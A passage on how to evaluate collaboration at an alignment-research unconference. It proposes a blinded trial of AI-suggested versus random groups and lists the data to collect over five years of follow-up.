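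The unconference could test such a tool at little extra cost. Two of the four rounds on the first day would use groups suggested by the tool, the other two would use random groups, and participants would not know which was which. Each event would give 180 pairs of each kind. If 4.9% of the random pairs and 8% of the AI-matched pairs wrote a proposal together, about six events would be enough to detect the difference. Without such a test, it is unclear whether AI matching leads to more joint proposals than random grouping.

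### What to record, and for how long

Lane and colleagues recommend planning for short-term and long-term results from the start, which helps justify the cost of collecting several kinds of data. For an alignment event, the list of results could look like this.

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before | How well each person knows each of the others, past joint papers, problem, methods, and who applied but did not attend |
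| During | The groups drawn, who actually came to them, and who proposed or joined each open session |
| Up to three months after | All joint applications, including unsuccessful ones, and which pairs are still in touch |
| One and two years after | Joint papers, preprints, software and online posts, and citations of each other's other work |
| Three to five years after | The same outputs, work with outsiders, and which early partnerships are still producing research |

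Organizers can easily leave out the survey of who knows whom, and they can't reconstruct the answers later. Scialog has asked participants whom they know since its first meeting in 2010, and *Catalyzing collaborations* used a four-point scale. Repeating the survey after three months would show whether new contacts last. The Australian conference study suggests that many don't.

The organiser should save the random draw and any alternative schedules that an algorithm produced. People will sometimes join a friend's group instead of their assigned one. The main analysis should still count them in their assigned group, because people who switch are unlikely to be typical.

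Badges can record who talked to whom, but at Harvard they gave usable data for only 74% of participants. RCSA records Scialog's discussions, and researchers are using the recordings to study how facilitators affect who speaks and who later works together. Alignment researchers may speak less freely about unpublished or sensitive work if they are being recorded. Attendance lists for the small groups would be enough for the trial, so badges and recordings should be optional.

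Lane and colleagues left out papers from the year of the event. Alignment researchers often publish within weeks, so doing the same here would discard some real results. The organiser could instead include early papers and ask each early paper's authors when they began it and whether they knew each other before the event.

Many organisers will have changed jobs before five years of follow-up are complete, and some of their organisations will have closed. Before the first event, organisers should therefore get participants' consent to long-term tracking, publish the analysis plan and arrange for a university or funder to collect the later data. Most of the data would come from public records, so collecting it might take a few weeks a year.
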